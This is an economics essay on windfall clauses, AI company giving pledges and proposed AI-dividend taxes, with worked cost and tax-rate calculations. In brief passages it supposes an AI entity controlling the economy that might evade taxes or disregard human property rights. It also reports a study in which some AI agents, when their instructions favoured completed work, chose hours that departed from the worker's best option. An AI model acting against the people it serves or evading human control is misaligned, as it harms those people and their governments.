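O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company can afford to sign because the promise costs little in expectation. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in 2010 dollars. If it succeeds, it owes $488.12 billion every year forever. They reduce each payment by 10 percent for every year of delay, since investors in internet software companies expect a return of roughly that much:

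expected cost = 0.01 × (488.12 × 0.9⁴¹ + 488.12 × 0.9⁴² + …) = 0.01 × $64.9 billion ≈ $649 million.

The usual method divides by 1.1 for each year instead of multiplying by 0.9, which gives about $1.08 billion. A large company could manage either sum. O'Keefe and colleagues compare their figure of $649 million with the $414 million, also in 2010 dollars, that the drug company Gilead Sciences gave away in 2015, the most of any company that year. If anything, this comparison makes the clause look too expensive, because Gilead gave its money in a single year and the $649 million covers all future payments.

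The cost is small mainly because the prospect of a windfall is worth so little to the company in this example. By the same method, the $5 trillion a year has an expected value of only about $6.7 billion, and the clause takes a tenth of that. Expected future profits matter much more to leading AI companies now. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) puts OpenAI's value at $1.25 trillion. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, so most of that value must come from profits investors expect later.

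How much a clause would cost such a company depends on how those expected profits are distributed. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion because it might succeed and then earn a constant profit forever, starting in ten years, when world product is $160 trillion. If it fails, it is worth nothing. With a 10 percent discount rate and no taxes, the profit it must earn after a success, and the cost of signing, are as follows:

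| Chance of success | Annual profit after success | Share of world product | Cost of signing today | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.7 trillion | 0.4% | $12 billion | 0.8% |
| 25% | $1.4 trillion | 0.9% | $13 billion | 0.9% |
| 10% | $3.5 trillion | 2.2% | $170 billion | 11% |
| 5% | $7.1 trillion | 4.4% | $235 billion | 16% |

The clause is still cheap if investors expect a fairly likely success of moderate size, but it costs hundreds of times as much as the 2020 estimate if they are paying for a small chance of something enormous. We can't determine from the valuation alone which is closer to the truth. NVIDIA's current profits are about a quarter of 1 percent of world product, so a company can be worth trillions without coming near the 20 percent band.

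The higher figures would also weaken the legal case for signing. Delaware courts require a company's gifts to be reasonable, and they use the limit on tax deductions as a guide. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as they would judge stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him over $5.3 billion, although investors had valued the whole company at $100 million earlier that year. This argument is strong for a promise that costs a few hundred million dollars. Directors who gave up 11 percent of a company's value would find that harder to justify, though Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose.

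### Objections from corporate taxation

O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argue against the worry that the clause would discourage innovation, because it applies only at extremely unlikely levels of profit, which therefore make up very little of a company's expected value. But an unlikely profit can still account for most of a company's expected value, as in the last row of the table, where the whole value comes from a 5 percent chance. In that case, the clause would matter to investors from the start.

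Supporters of windfall clauses have three other replies to the concern that a pledge would discourage innovation. First, companies will sign only if they expect the benefits, such as better relations with staff and governments, to exceed the costs. Second, innovation in AI can also harm outsiders, so somewhat less of it may be acceptable. Third, if companies earn windfall profits, the gains from innovation will already be so large that sharing them matters more than producing more. The third reply seems weaker, because investors decide whether to fund innovation before anyone knows whether there will be gains to share.

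A clause might also send capital to companies that haven't signed. If a signatory and a non-signing rival have equally good prospects, a new investor will choose the rival. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and suggest that signatories pay in shares instead of cash. The company could then sell new investors preferred shares, which claim windfall profits before the charity's shares do. The new investors would get about the same return as they would from the rival, and the founders and earlier investors would bear the cost.

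This could work for a company that needs little new money. But a company that raises hundreds of billions of dollars through preferred shares might leave little for the charity, and it may have to rewrite its charter to create those shares. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

O'Keefe and colleagues defend targeting companies instead of rich shareholders because the few companies that might earn a windfall are much easier to identify than the many people who might get rich from one, and because companies are more sensitive to public pressure. The theoretical case for a corporate tax rate of zero, which Larks used against the clause, has also become weaker. In 2020 the economists Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning re-examined Judd's model of saving and found that if people are not very willing to postpone consumption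 for a better return, the best long-run tax on capital is positive and can be high. The right rate therefore depends on evidence about saving, though a tax on investment can still do harm.

Those who own shares when the company signs the pledge would bear much of the burden. If the clause costs 11 percent of the company's expected value, the share price should fall by about that much, so later buyers would pay less and could still expect a normal return. Workers could bear some of the burden too, if the company invests less and other businesses have fewer good tools. O'Keefe and colleagues note that existing corporate taxes also seem to fall on workers, though less than on shareholders. Some of the company's staff might willingly accept lower wages. One study they cite found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38 percent lower wages than companies with a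 poor one.

Others may think that 50 percent is too low. Bostrom's original version gave away everything above the ceiling, and a tax on pure rents could approach 100 percent without doing harm. But under the American rules on deductions, the company would still owe 19 cents in tax on an extra dollar of profit, so a clause that took more than about 81 percent of that dollar would leave shareholders worse off whenever profits rose. A rate above that would require a change in the tax law. Higher rates would also make companies less willing to sign, unless a strong clause gives them something a weak one can't.

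### When companies would want to sign

Safety might be such a gain. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to an earlier model of a race between AI companies by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each company chooses how much of its capability to give up for safety. The company with the most capability left wins, and its level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the chance that the world avoids a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a company, and a disaster is worth 0.

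Let r measure how bad companies consider losing to a rival, from 0 if it is as good as winning to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. Let d measure, on the same scale, how bad they consider the winnings going to charity. When companies know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by r, up to a maximum of 1. A rival that hates losing takes less care over safety, which forces the leader to do the same.

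If the winner gives a share k of its winnings to charity, winner and loser end up closer together. In the safety calculation, r falls to

r × (1 − k) / (1 − k × d).

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, r is 0.5 and d is 0.2. These are the results for different pledges:

| Share pledged (k) | Chance of avoiding disaster | Value to the leader | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
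| 20% | 48% | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader gains from the pledge because most of a safe prize is worth more than all of a dangerous one. The leader's best choice is the smallest pledge that makes the race completely safe. The 20 percent rate in the illustrative schedule would help only a little.

Bova and colleagues also ask whether companies would sign before they know who is ahead. With two companies, r set to 0.5 and typical values for the rest, the race ends in disaster about 23 percent of the time, and both companies gain from pledging everything if d is at most about 0.4. With five companies, their formulas give a disaster risk of 45 percent, and signing is worthwhile if d is at most about 0.67. When d is 0.67, companies would rather lose to a rival than give the winnings to charity, but they sign anyway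 because the race is so dangerous.

In one proposed design, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Signatories then can't lose investors to a company that hasn't signed, which addresses the worry about capital more neatly than preferred shares do. But if even one company refuses, perhaps a laboratory in another country, the clause doesn't take effect for anyone.

Bova and colleagues seem too optimistic in concluding that companies would rarely want to leave a windfall clause after learning who is ahead. A leader whose lead is at least r can be safe without a clause, so the pledge only costs it money. The assumptions in their two-company example imply a lead that large about 56 percent of the time. The clause may still be worth signing in advance, but it would need to bind the company that ends up far ahead, which is also the one most likely to earn a windfall. The model treats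 capabilities as given, so it can't show whether a clause would reduce investment.

### What AI companies have promised

No leading AI company appears to have signed a clause like the one in the 2020 proposal, but OpenAI once had a stricter limit. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and its nonprofit parent was to receive anything above that. An investor who put in $10 million could collect at most $1 billion. The marginal rate therefore jumped from zero to 100 percent at a point that depended on the investor's return instead of the company's size, which made the cap closer to a tax on rents than the windfall schedule is.

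OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake of about 26 percent. At the end of 2025, it held about $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year and approved another $1 billion in the eight months to December 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026).

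With corporate tax at 21 percent, the nonprofit's 26 percent stake would bring in more than the windfall schedule until OpenAI's profits reached about 11 percent of gross world product. Replacing the old cap with this stake probably gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI does moderately well and less if it does extremely well, which is the case the windfall clause was meant for.

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their own shares. Sataua (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the pledged shares were worth about $79.4 billion at the last private price before the company went public. The Associated Press estimated their value at $112 billion at the offer price, as Faisal reports. The promises cost other shareholders nothing, so they should not discourage anyone from investing in the company. But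 the company's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, without fixed dates or recipients. The founders can also give away 98 percent of their shares and still help decide how to cast the 50.1 percent of votes they control together.

The fund described in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) is probably the nearest thing to a windfall clause. The company proposed to commit 5 percent of its shares, and to let the board add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If each rise compounds on the last, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions and bring the total to 15 percent. The proposal resembles a variant that O'Keefe and colleagues thought especially promising, in which a company's obligations depend on its market value. They also considered payment in shares, so that a company without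 profits would not have to find cash.

By late November the fund held 846.8 million shares, worth roughly $74 billion by Faisal's account. With a 5 percent stake, it would receive more than the windfall schedule requires until Anthropic's profits reached about 1.2 percent of world product. With 15 percent, it would do so until they reached about 2.3 percent. But the board decides whether to make the additions, and the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. In October, Anthropic had not decided who would receive the money or govern the fund, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

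## AI-dividend taxes when wages shrink

Mirrlees's low tax rates depend on how much a country loses when its most productive people work less. If an AI system can do most of a surgeon's job, the country loses little when the surgeon works fewer hours, so a high tax on surgeons does less harm. But surgeons would probably also earn less, so the tax would raise less money. A government that relied on taxing wages would then need another source of revenue.

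A large fall in wages would shrink a major source of government revenue. Windfall Trust, a group that studies how to share the gains from AI, reports in *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* that workers receive 50 to 70 percent of national income around the world and that labour taxes provide nearly half of government revenue in developed countries. Nobody knows whether wages will shrink that much. Sam Altman said in May 2026 that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, according to *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) in the Washington newspaper Roll Call.

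### The most a wage tax can raise

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the largest share of output that a government could collect by taxing wages. In their model, output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α),

where A is productivity, K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of output that goes to capital. When people keep 1 percent less of their wages, they work e percent less. This e covers only the supply of labour, whereas the elasticity in the top-rate formula covers every change in reported income.

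If α is 0.9, a 10 percent fall in work reduces output by only about 1 percent. Hourly wages rise as labour becomes scarcer, which makes up for most of the lost tax revenue. In general, revenue is proportional to t × (1 − t)^(e × (1 − α)), and it peaks at

t = 1 / (1 + e × (1 − α)).

The government then collects a fraction (1 − α) × t of output. With e at 0.5, the results are:

| Capital's share (α) | Wage tax that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
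|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 87% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 9.5% |

As labour matters less, the rate that raises the most revenue approaches 100 percent, but the revenue falls towards zero. These rates are upper limits, since a government that cared about workers would set much lower ones. The calculation also holds the capital stock fixed, although lower output would leave people with less to invest.

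Total wages can rise even as their share of output falls. Suppose AI raised capital's share from 0.33 to 0.9 and also raised output tenfold. Total wages would be about 50 percent higher, and a wage tax of roughly 25 percent would raise as much as all American taxes do now. But capital income would be 27 times as high. Korinek and Lockwood accept that labour earnings could rise in absolute terms, but reply that measures of social welfare tend to emphasise relative inequality. If AI makes the economy grow this fast, the main reason for AI-dividend taxes is inequality, since wage taxes could still pay for today's schools and hospitals.

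### Consumption taxes while people do the spending

Korinek and Lockwood expect the best tax system to change in two stages. In the first, wages matter less, but people still own the machines and do most of the spending, so consumption taxes should become the main source of revenue. With a 25 percent tax on everything people buy, $100 of wages buys $80 of goods, the same as with a 20 percent tax on wages. But the consumption tax also takes a fifth of the purchasing power of someone who already has $1 billion.

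The tax doesn't discourage saving as long as the rate stays constant. An owner who spends $100 million today loses a fifth of it to the tax. If the owner invests the money until it doubles and then spends it, the tax still takes a fifth. An annual tax on investment returns would take a larger share from the owner who waits.

Consumption taxes also have limits, because people evade them or avoid them by doing more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. The harm grows roughly with the square of the rate, so a 50 percent tax does about four times as much damage as a 25 percent tax. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States could replace all its present taxes with a consumption tax of 37.5 percent. By the same arithmetic, a public dividend worth another 10 percent of GDP would raise the rate to about 53 percent.

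If the government can't raise the consumption tax further, Korinek and Lockwood would add a tax on the normal return to capital. A small tax does very little harm because people's saving decisions start out efficient, and it immediately moves money from large capital owners to everyone else.

A consumption tax may also fail to reach the largest AI fortunes. In GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), a seminar transcript, the Brookings economist William Gale points out that it doesn't tax people who save to found a dynasty. A founder with $50 billion who buys $50 million of goods a year would pay $12.5 million a year under a 25 percent tax, or 0.025 percent of the fortune. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the rest is taxed when somebody spends it. Until then, the founder keeps the influence that comes with the money, and a later government might cut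 the rate.

### Taxes on capital that AI systems own

In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the output and use much of it for purposes that don't benefit people. Taxes on wages and human consumption would then miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which a single AI entity owns all the capital and people live entirely on the tax it pays.

Each year, the entity spends a fixed fraction of its resources on its own goals. The government taxes what remains, and the entity reinvests the rest. A higher tax gives people more to consume now but leaves less capital to tax later, so Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the best rate is

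t = 1 − β,

where β is the human discount factor, the value that people place today on a unit of well-being next year. With β at 0.96, the rate is 4 percent.

This rate doesn't depend on how fast the capital grows, but that is a special feature of the logarithm. Let σ measure how willing people are to postpone consumption in order to have more later, with σ equal to 1 in the logarithmic case. Let G be the factor by which the capital would grow each year without the tax. The best rate is then

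t = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ − 1).

When σ is 0.5 and G is 1.2, it is about 11 percent. People in this example expect to be much richer later and are less willing to wait, so they take more now.

Suppose the capital starts the year at $100 trillion and, after the entity's own spending, grows to $120 trillion. A 4 percent tax collects $4.8 trillion and lets the capital grow by 15 percent a year. The 11 percent tax (10.6 percent before rounding) collects $12.7 trillion but reduces that growth to 7 percent a year. After 14 years, the lower tax would give people more to consume each year than the higher one.

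These rates are lower than the 50 percent in a windfall clause, but they apply to the whole stock of capital, while the clause applies to profits. The $4.8 trillion is 24 percent of that year's $20 trillion gain, and the $12.7 trillion is 63 percent. If the capital grew by 4 percent a year, a 4 percent tax would take slightly more than the whole gain.

Korinek and Lockwood's model assumes that nobody stops working because of the tax, that the entity has nowhere to move, and that it spends the same fraction of its resources on its own goals whatever the rate. The most doubtful assumption is that the entity pays the tax, since a government might struggle to collect anything from an entity that controlled the whole economy. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, concede that redistribution policies would become irrelevant if AI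 systems disregarded human property rights. Korinek and Lockwood also give the entity's welfare no weight, which utilitarians would have to reconsider if AI systems turned out to have welfare.

The result may be more useful in a less extreme case that Korinek and Lockwood mention, where a few people own the AI industry and already consume about as much as they want. Korinek and Lockwood also apply the result to a nonprofit that runs advanced AI for everyone's benefit, and conclude that it should pay out about 4 percent of its resources a year. Four percent of the OpenAI Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 was about $6.7 billion, far more than it gave away that year.

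### Taxing machines used in production

Another of Mirrlees's results bears more directly on AI taxes. In 1971 he and Peter Diamond showed that a government should usually avoid taxing what businesses use to produce other things, even if it badly needs the revenue.

Suppose an accounting firm can prepare a tax return with $100 of AI services or $110 of a clerk's time. A 20 percent tax on AI raises the price of the AI services to $120, so the firm uses the clerk. The return now costs society $10 more to produce, and the government collects nothing from the tax. A tax on the finished return would raise money without changing how the firm prepares it.

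For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on computing hardware and robots are mostly a mistake while people remain the main consumers. Gale also objects to robot taxes on practical grounds. He says that defining a robot as any technology that saves labour would include washing machines and Microsoft Windows.

Bill Gates, who supports taxes on robots and AI tokens, argues that the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Average tax rates partly support this claim. Across the OECD, income tax and social insurance take an average of 34.9 percent of employers' labour costs, according to Windfall Trust, while the average corporate tax rate is 20.2 percent and applies only to profits. But a government could reduce the imbalance by taxing wages less, without making useful machines more expensive.

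The stronger argument for taxing machines is that Diamond and Mirrlees's proof assumes the government can tax each kind of labour at its own rate. An income tax can't do this, because a clerk and a plumber who both earn $50,000 pay the same. If AI pushes down clerks' wages, a tax on AI can help clerks in particular by keeping up demand for their work.

In several models in the Mirrlees tradition, some tax on machines can be optimal. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) concludes that governments should tax robots while the workforce still includes routine workers who can no longer change occupation, and stop once those workers have retired. *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel, 2023) finds that the best policy could be either a tax or a subsidy. For the United States it is a tax, but the welfare gain is small and becomes negligible as robots get cheaper. *Robots,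 Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) shows that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even though inequality rises.

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. Its model has cognitive workers, such as accountants, and manual workers, such as electricians. The model assumes that adding AI lowers cognitive workers' wages relative to manual workers' wages, while adding traditional machinery does the opposite.

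If accountants are paid more than electricians, the government wants to move money from accountants to electricians without tempting accountants to cut their earnings to an electrician's level. AI narrows the gap in hourly pay, so an accountant would have to work longer than before to earn what an electrician earns. This makes cutting back less attractive, so the government should subsidise AI.

The conclusion reverses if AI makes accountants the poorer group. Suppose accountants earn $40 an hour and electricians $60. An accountant who works 1,500 hours earns $60,000, which an electrician could earn in 1,000 hours. If a tax on AI raised accountants' pay to $42, an electrician would need 1,050 hours to match them. Electricians would be less tempted to cut their hours, so the government could tax them a little more to help accountants. The government should therefore tax AI and subsidise traditional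 machinery and manual work. Growiec and colleagues find that adding a universal basic income would not change this.

They describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. That description doesn't quite fit the model, because nobody in it can change type. The condition in the proof is that electricians are tempted to earn as little as accountants do. Either way, the turning point seems to require a large fall in the relative pay of cognitive workers. The American payroll study found that employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen but their pay had changed much less, so the turning point may still be some way off.

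All these models justify a tax on machines by its effect on relative wages, so the justification disappears if wages shrink to almost nothing. Similarly, Korinek and Lockwood, citing work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, say that using taxes to steer innovation towards tools that assist workers becomes ineffective once labour has lost most of its value.

### Income earned through AI agents

People may also let AI agents decide how much they work. A delivery driver might use an agent that accepts shifts automatically, and the agent's supplier might prefer the driver to accept more. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) examines how this changes the best income tax.

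The Mirrlees model assumes that people choose their own hours, so the last dollar they earn is only just worth the effort. An agent can accept more work than the driver would choose. Suppose the driver's last hour pays $25 before tax and $20 after tax, but the driver would need $30 to make it worthwhile. The driver is $10 worse off for working that hour, or 40 cents for each dollar earned before tax. A higher tax that leads the agent to accept fewer shifts then helps the driver as well as raising revenue, so the best tax rate is higher. If the agent accepts too few shifts, the best rate is lower.

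At the top of the income scale, Zhang and colleagues' condition takes the same form as the formula for innovation, except that x is now the earner's own gain from one more dollar of income, after counting the extra work, measured in dollars of public revenue. If an AI founder with a g of 0.001 loses 40 cents on that dollar, x is −0.0004, which has no visible effect on the rate. The correction therefore hardly changes the tax on AI fortunes, though it could matter a good deal for drivers.

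Even for drivers, a government would struggle to know which way to adjust the tax. Zhang and colleagues ran 4,500 trials in which five AI models chose a worker's weekly hours from 27 options. When told only to pick the option that scored best for the worker, the models did so almost every time. When the instructions also favoured completed work, Claude mostly kept to the worker's best option, GPT-mini mostly chose longer hours and GLM mostly chose shorter ones. The workers were invented, but even with real workers, a government couldn't tell from tax records which kind of agent had produced their earnings. Zhang and colleagues add that limiting platforms or letting users overrule the agent could address the problem more directly than taxes.

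### What the proposals would tax

Proposals for AI-dividend taxes differ mainly in what they tax, and that determines which response limits the rate:

| Proposal | What it taxes | Response most likely to limit the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Sales of AI output | Businesses use less AI |
| Compute tax | Chips and data centres | Companies build fewer of them, or build them abroad |
| Annual levy on shares | The market value of companies | Investors demand higher returns, and companies stay private |
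| One-off transfer of shares | The wealth of existing owners | Investors fear another transfer |
| Higher global minimum tax | The profits of multinationals | Companies shift profits, and countries stay out |

Skilled people working less, which is the limit in Mirrlees's model, is not the main problem for any of them.

The House bill that Osmonbekov describes, by Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, would charge large AI companies 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The rates would rise once unemployment exceeded 5 percent, and the money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care. OpenAI's revenue is about $10 billion a quarter, so a 3 percent charge would raise $1.2 billion a year from the company, or about $3.40 for each American.

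A company that makes no profit, such as OpenAI, would still pay a tax on revenue. But the tax takes the smallest share of profit from the companies most likely to be earning rents. A 3 percent tax on revenue takes 30 percent of the profit of a company with a 10 percent margin, but only 4.5 percent for a company with NVIDIA's margin of 67 percent. The link to unemployment would raise more money when people most need help, though AI companies would also pay more in recessions unrelated to AI.

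Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers buy them, exempting businesses as a value-added tax does. Roll Call reports that Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow has proposed nearly the opposite, a token tax on commercial uses of AI to fund apprenticeships. Diamond and Mirrlees warned against this kind of tax on production.

A token tax may not raise revenue for long either. In their survey of redistribution policies, Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become so abundant that its share of income eventually shrinks towards zero. If AI can do all essential work, nearly all income then goes to the owners of scarce physical capital, such as chips and robots. NVIDIA's profits and OpenAI's losses in 2026 fit this pattern, though both may be temporary. If they are right, a tax on compute has a growing base. But Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave people's preferences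 unspecified, so their survey can identify what to tax but not how high the rate should be.

Companies can also place chips abroad more easily than they can move their customers there. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden have each proposed taxes aimed at data centres, and Warren's would fall on the energy they use. Senator Mike Rounds replied to such ideas that if the United States taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". This is a good argument against a heavy tax on American data centres, but a weaker one against a tax on AI services sold to American consumers, because that tax would apply wherever the model ran.

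Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed an American Equity Fund that would tax ownership and pay every adult. Large companies would pay 2.5 percent of their market value into the fund each year in shares, and land would also be taxed. In the GovAI seminar, Altman said that a wealth tax on people would be too difficult to administer, whereas a company has a share price that everyone wants to go up.

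After ten years, the fund would have collected about 22 percent of a company. Investors who want a 10 percent return would need about 12.8 percent before the levy, so companies might drop projects that return between 10 and 12.8 percent. Like Korinek and Lockwood's tax on AI-owned capital, the levy falls on the whole value of a company, including the part that earns only a normal return. While people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would tax that return only to supplement consumption taxes, if the government couldn't raise those any further. Gale liked the idea of making everybody an owner but worried that people would move their money into things the levy doesn't cover, such as gold and art.

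The Sanders bill would make a one-time transfer to the government of half the shares of each AI company with annual revenue of at least $200 million, and would give the government as many board seats as the other owners (杨, 2026, *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税*). The transfer is very large, but it would discourage new investment less than a 50 percent tax on profits would, because someone who buys newly issued shares afterward receives their full return. The loss falls on people who already owned the company, much like the one-off levy on existing wealth that is efficient in Korinek and Lockwood's model.

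That holds only if investors believe the government won't do it again. If the bill also applied to start-ups that later passed $200 million, their investors would expect to lose half the returns from any success. A project that costs 100 and returns 1,000 would then need a 20 percent chance of success to break even, instead of 10 percent. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned that affected companies could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

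The promised dividend of $1,000 a person also looks optimistic. McNeal reports that it assumes a fund worth about $7 trillion that pays out 5 percent a year. A half stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic, at their late-2026 values, would be worth about $1.4 trillion and pay about $200 a person. The rest would have to come from other companies or from rising share prices. Companies that lose money rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares every year to pay the public.

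Sanders has compared the plan with the public wealth funds of Norway and Alaska. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that pay for such funds. The objection seems right about investment, because oil is in the ground whether or not anyone expects to profit from it, but somebody has to build an AI company.

A government can avoid most of these problems by buying shares at the market price or accepting them as a gift. President Trump said in June 2026 that the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Taxpayers pay full price for shares the government buys, so the public gains on average only what any investor would. Korinek and Lockwood value such stakes mainly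 as insurance, because the shares should do best if AI transforms the economy, which is also when wages are most likely to fall.

The Windfall Trust would instead build on the 2021 global tax agreement. It suggests raising the minimum corporate tax rate for the largest multinationals from 15 percent to perhaps 25 percent, and estimates that this would bring in at least $400 billion more a year. If governments shared that equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $50. This is close to the $49 in O'Keefe and colleagues' example of a windfall clause, but most of it would come from companies that don't build AI, and it wouldn't depend on any company earning trillions.

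The plan would also move tax revenue towards the countries where a company's customers live. One part of the 2021 agreement would let those countries tax a quarter of any profit above 10 percent of revenue. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $100 billion on revenue of $200 billion, and a tenth of its revenue comes from France. Those countries could tax $20 billion of the profit, and France's part would be $2 billion. The Windfall Trust would gradually raise the share from a quarter to as much as a half. At a half, France could tax $4 billion, and the company's total tax bill would not change much.

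Companies might respond by splitting into smaller firms or shifting profits to countries outside the agreement. A bigger obstacle is that the United States has stalled the part of the agreement that shares out profits, and the minimum tax is going ahead without applying to American multinationals. These currently include most of the companies an AI-dividend tax would need to reach.
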